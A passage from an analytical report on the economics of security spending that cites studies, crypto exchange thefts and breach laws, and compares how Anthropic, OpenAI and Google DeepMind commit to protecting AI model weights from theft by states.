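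Some secrets are so exposed that a moderate security budget hardly protects them. In Gordon and Loeb's second class of formula, spending $100,000 might cut a 50% chance of a breach to 25%, but a 95% chance only to 90%. With $400,000 at stake, they calculate that extra security pays only if the starting chance is between about 10% and 70%. Their example of a very exposed secret is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its divisions, because too many people could leak it for the firm to control them all. An AI company's research secrets are closer to this example than its weights are, because people can reveal research secrets in conversation.

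### Losses that fall on other people

In the examples so far, the firm bears the whole loss. Baksy and Caratelli use evidence that disruption spreading through supply chains raises the total loss from a cyberattack to about four times the direct loss. Suppose a breach costs the firm $10 million and society as a whole $40 million, including the firm's loss. With v at 0.5 and a at 0.00001, the best spending for society is $1.31 million, but the firm still spends $607,000 because it doesn't bear the other $30 million. Spending the extra $707,000 would reduce society's expected loss by $1.41 million.

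The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities like this may lead American companies to underinvest in security even when they act rationally. The size of the shortfall is less clear. Under the formula, spending should more than double in this example, but in Baksy and Caratelli's model, the government subsidy that maximises economic output raises firms' security investment by only about 11%.

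*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the security engineer Ross Anderson, uses bank fraud to show how much security depends on who pays for the losses. If a US customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered waves of fraud. US banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because liability gave them a reason both to invest in security and to spend the money effectively.

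Anderson also describes an argument by the economist Hal Varian that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop hackers from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

Firms can also spend too much on their own security if it only sends thieves elsewhere. Suppose two exchanges hold equal amounts of cryptocurrency and a thief will rob whichever is weaker. Each has a reason to outspend the other, but the thief still robs one of them. Bono argues that this leads firms to spend too much on private defence and share too little information about attacks, even though sharing would help every defender, but has not proved this for a market with many defenders. The argument should apply more to cryptocurrency exchanges, where a thief has many similar targets, than to the few companies with leading AI models, since a state may want to steal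 from all of them.

### Buyers who cannot judge security

Customers could push firms to spend more on security by choosing the safest firm, but they usually can't tell which one that is. Anderson compares this to a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. A cryptocurrency exchange that raises its fees to pay for better security has a similar problem, because customers can compare fees but can't check how easily a thief could take over an engineer's laptop.

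Certificates don't reliably solve this, because the seller often pays for the inspection and can shop around for a lenient inspector. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* cites a study in which about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large company, because dishonest sites had more reason to buy a certificate.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2022), a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients can't see how much the firms invest in protecting them. In the model, the firms invest too little, and a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by making firms rather than clients bear the losses from attacks.

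### Weak suppliers

A firm's security also depends on other firms. Suppose a thief can reach an AI company through any of ten organisations, including the company itself, and each has a 5% chance of a breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 40%. If the company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 38%.

Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian in which security depends either on everyone's total effort or on whoever makes the least effort. Adding participants makes the system safer if total effort matters, but less safe if the least effort does. Finding flaws in shared software depends mostly on total effort, so AI that helps many people search can make everyone safer. Guarding a secret that ten suppliers can reach depends more on the supplier that makes the least effort. The Mythos Preview and Cathedral incidents at Anthropic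 fit this pattern, since both relied partly on weaknesses at other companies.

Weak suppliers also make a firm's own security less worthwhile. In the example, cutting the firm's own risk by four percentage points reduces its total risk by only about 2.5 points, because a thief might still get in through a supplier. The firm could get more for its money by paying for its suppliers' security or by giving fewer of them access.

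### Insurance

Insurers could encourage better security by charging careful customers less. They see claims from many firms, so over time they could learn which measures prevent losses. Many insurers already require a security audit before they sell a policy. But an insured firm has less to lose from a breach, and the insurer can't watch everything it does. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models attackers who respond to what groups of firms spend on protection, and finds that insurance may reduce total investment in security.

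Anderson and Moore think the risk of many customers suffering losses at once holds back the market for cyber insurance. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the customers all use the same software and a single flaw would expose them all, it instead faces a 1% chance a year of paying $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs far larger reserves and has to charge more.

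AI could make this problem worse, because thieves using the same model may find the same flaws and use them against many companies at once. Both papers are older than today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of how insurance can fail than of how insurers behave now.

### Who pays when thieves take coins or weights

Insurance works better for stolen coins than for stolen weights. Coins have a market price and their disappearance is easy to prove, so an insurer can work out what it owes. An AI company whose weights leak may find it hard to prove how much business it lost. A policy that protects only the company also would not cover people harmed by misuse of the model.

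Binance could measure its October 2026 loss and covered it itself. An exchange that expects to pay for thefts has roughly the right incentive to prevent them. Not every cryptocurrency service has that incentive. When KelpDAO set its security budget, for example, it had little reason to consider the harm a theft could do to Aave.

The gap could be much wider for weights. Suppose a stolen model costs its owner $10 million in lost business but does $1 billion of harm in total. With the same v and a as in the main example, the best amount for society would be nearly $7 million, but the company would spend $607,000. Even if courts made the company pay for all the harm, it could not lose more than it owns, so others would still bear part of the loss from a large enough disaster.

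Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses or national assets, and the theft of a very capable AI system's weights could involve both. A company that fears ruin should spend more than their formula gives, because it would pay extra to avoid even a small chance of such a loss. But fearing its own ruin gives the company no reason to count harm to others.

Distillation may further reduce the company's incentive to spend on security. If rivals have already copied much of a model's ability this way, the owner would lose less additional business if the weights were stolen, but the theft could be just as dangerous to outsiders.

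The two assets also differ in how much owners learn from thefts. The formula assumes that the firm knows its chance of a breach, but a real firm has to guess. If the firm in the main example thinks the chance is 5% when it is really 50%, it will spend about $124,000 instead of $607,000. A visible theft from a similar exchange could correct that guess and raise its spending nearly fivefold, even though the real danger has not changed. Early thefts could do the most good by correcting such underestimates. But if someone copies a model's weights without being detected, neither the owner nor its competitors learn of the theft, and they may take the lack of bad news as a sign that their security works.

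The best way to spend the money may also differ between protecting funds and protecting model weights. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a defender who can pay to find flaws before an attack or to repair the system faster afterwards. Faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. It would have helped Binance only if staff had reacted within minutes. Copying a leading model's weights can take days, so an AI company could gain a lot from catching the thief early.

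Making owners pay for the harm suits coins better than weights, because victims can't seek payment until they know that a theft happened and who failed to prevent it. A minimum security standard suits weights better because it applies whether or not anyone notices a theft. Government subsidies for security could also help. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, they can raise economic output, while bailouts for firms after an attack reduce it.

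## Do thefts lead firms to spend more on security?

Companies usually spend more on security after a break-in, but the studies that have measured the increase found it was small. Most of these studies cover stolen customer records. American states have made companies announce such thefts since California's law took effect in 2003, so researchers have thousands of cases to compare. Customer records resemble model weights in that the company still has its own copy after a theft, and much of the harm falls on other people.

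### After a firm's own breach

Job advertisements give an early sign of how a firm responds to a breach. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) uses online advertisements posted in the United States between 2010 and 2020 to compare 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach with 87,628 that never had one. It measures whether each organisation advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month. The estimate is the change at breached firms minus the change at the other firms over the same period, so a rise in hiring common to both groups cancels out.

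After a breach was announced, the chance of advertising a cybersecurity job rose by 2.1 percentage points more at breached firms than at other firms. The difference was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. Breaches of paper and other physical records led to no such increase, which is good evidence that the digital break-ins caused the extra job advertising.

Breached firms also posted about 0.4 more cybersecurity job advertisements a month than they otherwise would have, an increase of about an eighth on their average of 3.2. A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the response. Cybersecurity advertisements at breached firms rose by 31%, but all their job advertisements rose by 26%, so most of the increase happened because the firms were growing anyway.

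The chance that a firm advertised for lawyers and public relations staff also rose by about two percentage points. The extra hiring across all three kinds of work added roughly $62,000 a year in wages per firm. That figure leaves out software, training and outside contractors, so total spending may have risen by more. Bana and colleagues followed firms for only six months after a breach. The effect was still growing at that point, so the study can't show whether it later faded.

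*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It matched each of 102 American organisations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed an attack, then compared the security products both groups used in 2018 and 2022. The table gives the average per organisation. The five functions, taken from a US government framework, are identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering.

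| Measure | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| Core product types, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| All product types, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Number of products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

Victims widened their protection more than the other organisations did, and the difference was still there two or three years after the attack. This is evidence that the response doesn't always fade within months. But victims added about 4.1 products each and the other organisations about 2.7, so about two-thirds of the victims' increase would probably have happened without an attack. This difference in the number of products was small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in the other three measures were not.

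Even after an attack, the average victim had no product for more than half of the five functions. The database may miss some products, and it doesn't record what products cost or how well firms used them.

Companies also respond by saving money. Garg's *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* found that firms raised their cash from 23% of assets to 26.87% after an attack, and that the increase lasted for years. For a firm with $1 billion of assets, that is nearly $39 million. This is far more than the $62,000 of wages in the hiring study, though the samples were different, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable. Cash helps a firm survive another attack but doesn't make one less likely. Binance used its reserves in this way in October 2026, when it promised in its *Security Incident Update* to use an emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses.

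### Why the response is small

A breach often costs a company less than its customers might expect. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examines a breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The firm's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Share prices tend to recover within days, according to the Singapore university NTU (2026). Bana and colleagues cite a review in which listed companies lost only about 0.3% of their market value, apart from a few catastrophic cases.

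This fits the economics of losses that fall on other people. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023) point out in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* that a breach can hurt customers badly while hardly affecting the company that held their data. Such a company may be acting in its own interest when it makes only small changes.

Publicity can lead breached firms to spend more on security. Bana and colleagues measured how often news sites mentioned each breached firm and how often people searched for it on Google. When attention rose sharply, firms increased their cybersecurity hiring. Their hiring of lawyers and public relations staff rose much less. Breach size could partly explain this, since the very largest breaches also got the most coverage, but size and coverage were almost unrelated among breaches of fewer than a million records.

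So the hopeful argument has some support here, but only for thefts that become public, which a theft of model weights might never do.

### When another firm is robbed

Small thefts can prevent large ones only if firms learn from losses at other companies. There is less evidence on this than on how firms respond to their own breaches. Garg found that firms in the same industry and area as a victim also increased their cash holdings, so managers do notice these losses. After a peer suffers a breach, companies also report fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, and more of them have a cybersecurity expert in top management. Neither result measures how much more firms spend on security.

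Managers may simply copy one another. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers who chose products by copying what other firms bought. If one firm buys a product after a theft, copying can spread it quickly whether or not it is useful.

Executives talk about their competitors' losses. After thieves broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, Walmart's chief information officer stressed the need for continuous testing, according to *Information security breaches and IT security investments*. But Equifax left known problems unfixed even after its direct competitor Experian had suffered a huge breach. So it's hard to predict whether a particular firm will take such a warning seriously, even if the average firm does.

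### Does it help to spend after a breach?

Security spending seems to be more effective when firms make it before a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared investments that American healthcare organisations made before any incident (proactive) with those made after one (reactive). The data covered 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

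Kwon and Johnson estimated how security spending changed the hazard, which is the rate at which organisations that have not yet had a security failure go on to have one. In their analysis using estimated prices, each unit of proactive spending, made before any breach, multiplied the hazard by 0.960, a 4% reduction. Each unit of reactive spending, made after a breach, multiplied it by 0.998, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Ten units of proactive spending would therefore reduce the hazard by about a third, compared with 2% for ten units of reactive spending.

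The organisations chose when to spend, which makes the comparison less reliable. A hospital that buys protection early may also train its staff well, and one that buys it only after a breach may have deeper problems that the purchase doesn't solve. The researchers tried to correct for this, but no such correction is perfect. The data also predate today's ransomware gangs and AI agents.

If the result is right, an early theft helps the firms that learn from it more than it helps the victim. An exchange that improves its security because a competitor was robbed is still spending proactively. Spending by other firms is therefore the most useful response to a theft, but there is the least evidence that it happens.

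Kwon and Johnson found that proactive spending reduced the hazard less where organisations were under legal pressure. Each unit multiplied the hazard by about 0.991 instead of 0.960, a ratio of 1.032. Temple University suggests that organisations under a mandate may aim to satisfy the rule instead of studying the threats they face. That would be a problem for any security standard, including one for AI companies. The laws may still have made organisations safer overall, even if each extra dollar they spent achieved less.

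Other researchers have found that buying security products is not enough. Corey Angst, who led a study of hospitals, told Security Magazine that new technology must come with training and changed procedures, and that the benefits take time. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 listed American firms for eight years, found that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless awareness of the threats also rises. At Binance, security software did not detect the malicious coding test, and an engineer who distrusted unexpected job offers might have stopped the attack at no cost.

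However, Hajizada and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted security products before an incident were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. Together, these studies suggest that when a firm buys security products and how its staff use them matter as much as how much it spends.

### Laws that make breaches public

If publicity pushes firms to spend more on security, governments could create more publicity by requiring firms to announce their breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the theory that such laws lead firms to improve their security because they fear losing customers. California passed the first of these laws in the United States in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one.

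*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested whether California's disclosure law changed how firms maintained their websites. Web servers usually report their software version to visitors, and the Internet Archive had saved these reports for years. Murciano-Goroff used them to find out how old the software was at 213,810 companies, then compared companies based in California with companies based elsewhere. No other state had a similar law in force until 2005, so the comparison can isolate the effect of California's law for only a few years.

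The law made server software at Californian companies 1.8–2.8% newer, or about ten days on average and about a month for companies with the most popular websites. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach, so the change probably helped, but Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The benefit looks even smaller now that an attacker can turn some patches into working exploits within a day, because a company whose software was a year out of date is still exposed to nearly all the same flaws after making it ten days newer.

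The comparison may understate the effect, because companies in other states also had to notify any Californian customers, and some of them probably improved their security too.

Disclosure laws can help people even if firms do nothing, because warned customers can watch their accounts or cancel their cards. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used US consumer-protection records from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2% of the total. Some of that reduction may have come from customers' precautions, so it is weak evidence about whether firms spent more on security.

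Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws made breaches less common. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, with estimates precise enough to rule out a large effect. It suggests that inconsistent rules and poor communication with the public may explain why. Other work on the same laws found that breaches fell significantly and that affected firms were more likely to appoint executives with a background in information technology. Counts of announced breaches are hard to interpret because a law that forces firms to announce breaches can raise the count even while security improves.

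The evidence on spending is more consistent. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after the laws passed. According to *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, the increase came from firms in states with stricter laws and firms with a higher risk of a breach. At firms that did not invest more, the risk of a breach rose and executives profited more from selling their own shares. Some managers seem to have understood the danger and protected themselves instead of the company.

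### Rules about who pays

Banking has stronger examples of losses and rules that led firms to improve their security. In February 2016, thieves hacked into Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment orders. They requested nearly $1 billion from the central bank's account in New York and stole $81 million.

A year earlier, thieves had used SWIFT messages to steal about $12 million from an Ecuadorian bank, Banco del Austro. SWIFT later said that nobody had told it about that theft. This small early loss should have put other banks on guard, but they couldn't learn from it while the people involved kept it quiet.

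After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT set mandatory security controls for its customers, which then numbered more than 11,000 institutions. Each customer had to declare by the end of 2017 whether it met the controls. SWIFT let banks see one another's declarations and said it would report institutions that fell short to their regulators. A careless bank could therefore lose business with other banks, which partly solves the problem of buyers who can't judge security. SWIFT later required an independent assessment as well, because a bank can easily overrate its own defences. Thefts through the network continued, including one of about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018.

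American shops adopted chip cards after card networks changed who paid for fraud. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, but shops had little reason to buy chip readers because the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. From October 2015, the networks made either the bank or the shop pay, depending on which had not switched to chips.

Visa reported that by December 2018, counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers was 76% lower than in September 2015. Chips don't protect online purchases, though, where a thief needs only the card's details, and online card fraud grew. Visa had announced its chip-card rule in 2011, two years before the Target breach, so the breach did not cause the rule, though it probably made shops and banks take it more seriously.

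Britain has tried something similar with scams in which people send the money themselves. Since October 7, 2024, banks and payment companies have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a financial reason to look for money mules among its own customers, where previously it had little.

The effect of the British rule is harder to judge. Losses to these scams fell only 2% in 2024, to about £450 million, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year. Banks can also respond by delaying payments or turning away risky customers, so losses could fall without a rise in security spending.

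SWIFT's controls come closest to what model weights would need, because they apply even to customers that have never noticed an intrusion.

### Cryptocurrency firms in 2025 and 2026

Cryptocurrency firms react quickly to large thefts, though they say more about what they changed than about what it cost. Binance first responded in October 2026 by suspending deposits and withdrawals, cancelling the permission the thieves were using and bringing in investigators. By November 3, it had closed the routes the thieves had used and rebuilt or replaced the affected systems. It had also tightened control of employees' devices, improved the risk checks on its wallets and used more AI to detect suspicious behaviour, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* (2026). Fakti reports that Binance also plans a research fund for AI security on blockchains.

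Some of these measures directly address how the thieves got in. But all are reactive, and several concern weaknesses that Binance could have noticed in June, when it found the first infected computer.

After losing $1.5 billion to theft in February 2025, Bybit offered up to 10% of any recovered funds to people who helped trace and freeze them. The rewards would have cost about $150 million if all the money had been recovered. Such rewards can reduce the profit thieves expect, but they don't make a firm's systems harder to break into.

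The Binance theft also led other exchanges to act within two days. AsiaOne's *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist* (2026) reports that Coinbase adjusted the systems that store its cryptocurrency keys offline, "solely out of an abundance of caution". Exchanges also called for the industry to share more information about attacks. This fits the hopeful argument, because the exchanges acted on someone else's loss. But it's too early to know whether they will keep spending after the news coverage ends, and a quick adjustment to existing systems may have cost little.

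Regulators reacted too. South Korea's Financial Services Commission called an emergency meeting of local cryptocurrency companies four days after the theft, according to The Korea Times' *Korean crypto exchanges on alert after $6.3 bil. Binance heist* (2026). South Korean exchanges must already keep at least 80% of customers' cryptocurrency in cold wallets, which are offline. By late November, regulators were considering raising the minimum to nearly 99%, according to CryptoPotato's *South Korea Targets Risky Crypto Transfers With Stricter Checks and Mandatory Reporting*.

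The effect of such a rule depends on how much an exchange already keeps offline. Binance, which is not subject to the South Korean minimum, lost about 4.4% of its holdings, implying that it held roughly $145 billion. An 80% minimum would have let it keep up to $29 billion in hot wallets, so the rule would not have prevented the theft. A 99% minimum would have limited its hot wallets to about $1.45 billion, less than a quarter of what the thieves took.

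A higher minimum leaves less money immediately available, so customers may wait longer to withdraw, and staff have to approve and sign more transfers from cold wallets. Smaller exchanges may struggle to meet the requirement, according to CryptoPotato. They have to spread the cost of a secure signing procedure over fewer customers than a large exchange with millions.

Cold wallets are not completely safe either. Thieves took Bybit's coins from a cold wallet during what looked like a routine transfer to another wallet, by showing the employees who approved it a false version of the transaction. An exchange that keeps only 1% of its coins online will need to refill its hot wallets more often, which gives thieves more chances to interfere, so the rule would work best if the exchange also improved how it checks transfers.

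South Korean exchanges asked for clearer permission to suspend withdrawals, a cheaper measure. The law lets them do this for legitimate reasons, and an attack on their own systems would probably qualify. They are less sure whether they may suspend withdrawals because a different exchange has been robbed, according to The Korea Times. Pausing quickly could save a lot of money if the same attackers or flaw threatened several exchanges at once.

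### What bug bounties cost

Bug bounties, rewards for people who report security flaws, are one kind of preventive spending for which figures are published. According to The Block, cryptocurrency projects paid about $13.45 million through Immunefi for 837 valid reports in the first half of 2026, or about $16,000 per report. Thieves stole $972 million in the same period, so these bounty payments equaled about 1.4% of the amount stolen.

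At that price, bounties can be worthwhile even if most of the reported flaws would never have led to a theft. The median hack in the first half of 2026 took about $219,000. If thieves would otherwise have used one in 14 of the reported flaws to steal that amount each time, the bounties would have paid for themselves. However, many reports may describe flaws that thieves couldn't profit from, or flaws in projects with little money.

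Immunefi says its work has helped prevent more than $25 billion in losses. That figure is much harder to check than the payments, because it depends on what thieves would have done if nobody had reported the flaws. It is also about ten times what DeFi services lost in their worst year. A thief who found a flaw in software holding $1 billion could often have taken only part of the money, so the value of the funds at risk is a poor estimate of the loss prevented.

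Bug bounties could become cheaper or much more expensive as AI gets better at finding flaws. A researcher whose AI agent can scan thousands of smart contracts may accept a smaller reward for each flaw. But if the agents find many more flaws, projects will have more reports to check and more rewards to pay. Thieves can use the same agents, so if a project cuts its rewards too far, some people might steal the money instead of reporting the flaw.

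### Has the extra spending made theft harder?

World spending on security has grown for so long that it's hard to link the growth to particular thefts. The research company Gartner estimated that spending rose by 7.9% to $71.1 billion in 2014, the year after the Target breach, and by 8.2% to $76.9 billion in 2015, according to *Information security breaches and IT security investments*. In July 2025, Gartner forecast about $240 billion for 2026. That implies average growth of about 11% a year since 2015, though Gartner may have changed what it counts.

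Firms would have bought more protection in those years even if theft had stayed constant, because they used more computers and online services, new laws imposed new duties, and prices rose. Even the organisations in the ransomware study that escaped attack doubled their number of security products in four years. Rising security budgets in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that firms are responding to AI-assisted theft, unless budgets rise faster at exposed firms than at similar but less exposed ones.

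The large exchanges provide stronger evidence against the hopeful argument that thefts lead firms to spend more on security. The FBI publicly described TraderTraitor's fake job test in December 2024, after the DMM theft, yet the same trick worked at Binance in September 2026. Binance had nearly two years of warning, good reason to think it was a target, and enough money to pay for almost any defence.

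Binance may have improved its security a lot in those two years and still been robbed, because a skilled group needs to succeed only once. Exchanges have also become much better at surviving theft. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing most of its customers' bitcoins, whereas Binance could cover its loss itself, largely because it kept most of its coins offline. Exchanges learned to do that partly from earlier disasters. But the thieves still got whatever money others didn't manage to freeze, and they can use it to pay for attacks on other firms.

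The evidence on code exploits is more hopeful. The median loss per DeFi exploit fell by 75% between 2022 and 2025, about as much as total DeFi losses did. The Block reports that Immunefi credits continuous monitoring, bounties, auditing competitions and a growing number of researchers. Immunefi sells some of these services, but its explanation is plausible, because a DeFi service that has lost money to a flaw in its code knows fairly precisely what to fix and can copy the fix from others.

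But thieves now take most of the money stolen in hacks by targeting the people and systems around the code. Card fraud shifted in a similar way, moving online after shops installed chip readers. If thieves switched methods, better code may have prevented less theft than the fall in DeFi losses suggests.

Still, forcing thieves to switch to a more difficult method helps. Almost anyone can have an AI agent check a smart contract for flaws for about a dollar, but few groups can carry out the months of preparation and deception it took to rob Binance. Spending on better code has therefore probably kept many less skilled thieves away from large sums, even though it has not stopped the best ones. That protection will weaken if AI agents learn to run a long deception as cheaply as they now search code.

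## Are AI companies investing enough to protect model weights?

AI companies are probably not investing enough to stop states from stealing their best models. No leading company seems to publish what it spends on protecting weights, so outsiders have to judge from promises, progress reports and a few independent reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies, but none now promises to protect its weights from state hackers regardless of what its rivals do.

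### Anthropic's old promise

Anthropic had such a promise in place until February 2026. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of protection to what a model could do. If a model became dangerous enough, the company would need stronger protection before training or releasing it. Anthropic called these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are different from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

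Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security to protect weights from attackers who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 security to protect them from states as well. Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company never specified which controls ASL-4 would involve, but it wrote that the safeguards in its policy were achievable with enough investment and advance planning.

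Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025. Under its plans for that level, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website, employees get only temporary access to the weights, and need a hardware key and a colleague's approval. The plans also restrict company computers to approved software and include fake weight files that set off an alarm if a thief opens one. These files cost little and can reveal a theft that would otherwise be easy to miss.

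The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders controlled by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to bypass the public version's safeguards than to steal the weights.

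AI Lab Watch, which reviews AI companies' safety plans, objects to Anthropic's exception for insiders because outsiders often get in by hacking an employee, so a company that insiders can rob is also exposed to many outsiders. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 got in this way, by taking over engineers' work computers. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic added the exception because it could not meet the original standard in time. The exception makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

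### What changed in version 3

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept ASL-3 as a commitment but moved protection against states to the recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate the work of large research teams or replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

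Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by saying that it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but these results aren't enough to show that it is high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a clear threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

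The company also argued that a single firm might be unable to reach the higher levels of protection, citing RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's view supports this argument less than it seems to, because the abandoned promise was closer to SL4, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SL4 should stop a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones. But Anthropic had warned in the old policy that the most capable models might need more than ASL-4, so it could eventually have had to reach something like SL5.

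Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped to build better protection while competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. In an analysis published with the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund note that a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same capabilities without similar ones. The promise may also have discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to pay for very expensive protection or pause.

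Williams and Freund first disliked the new version but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still think the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would be especially useful for security, because it wouldn't depend on what rivals do or on an ambiguous test of a model's abilities.

The new policy makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their protections or delay until it can. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before either promise applies. AI Lab Watch points out that AI companies can't easily prove how secure they are, even if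 they want to. They have no equivalent of the security declarations that banks on SWIFT can show one another.

### Anthropic's progress so far

Anthropic now publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and reports whether it meets them. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are goals and not commitments. The roadmap still gives outsiders more detail about security work than they had before.

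One of Anthropic's goals was to build a small prototype of how it would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. It first set a deadline of May 15, 2026, for an inventory of the parts it would need and an estimate of costs and timing. On May 5, it moved the deadline to September 30 because it wanted to use the people and money for more ordinary improvements across the company. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it thought these would do more for safety, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

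By October 19, Anthropic (2026) had built the prototype and used it mainly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security, such as guards and secure buildings. It had started adding some of the controls to its real systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the wider improvements by July 1, 2027. But it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends that the industry have security around SL4 at that point. If both dates are right, Anthropic could have such a model for several months before it finishes these improvements, and it has not said that they will bring it to SL4. By the company's own standard, its planned investment looks too small or too late to protect the most dangerous models from states.

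### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has not said which attackers it expects to stop. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability during development as well. AI Lab Watch found the security standard for High models too vague for outsiders to check, but thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had not yet written the standard for Critical models at the time of that review.

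OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives more detail about individual controls. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and limits how quickly staff can send requests to systems that use the weights. It screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what a running model can send out. Outside auditors check its security against common business standards.

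These are sensible measures, and several resemble RAND's recommendations for SL2 and SL3. But two companies could both use encryption and multi-person approval and still differ greatly in how well they would resist a skilled attacker. The business audits mainly check whether a company manages security in an orderly way and follows its own controls. They are not designed to test whether it could resist a state's hackers.

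Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its policy easier to compare. According to AI Lab Watch, DeepMind's framework recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities. It recommends SL4 when AI does research with almost no human involvement, and SL3 for slightly less capable models. But DeepMind says these recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic's new position on state attackers is therefore close to the one DeepMind already held.

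| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | Does this depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, but not states or sophisticated insiders | Not at this level, but protection against states does |
| OpenAI | None named | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly those covered by SL2 to SL4, rising with the model's abilities | Yes |

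### What outsiders think of these efforts

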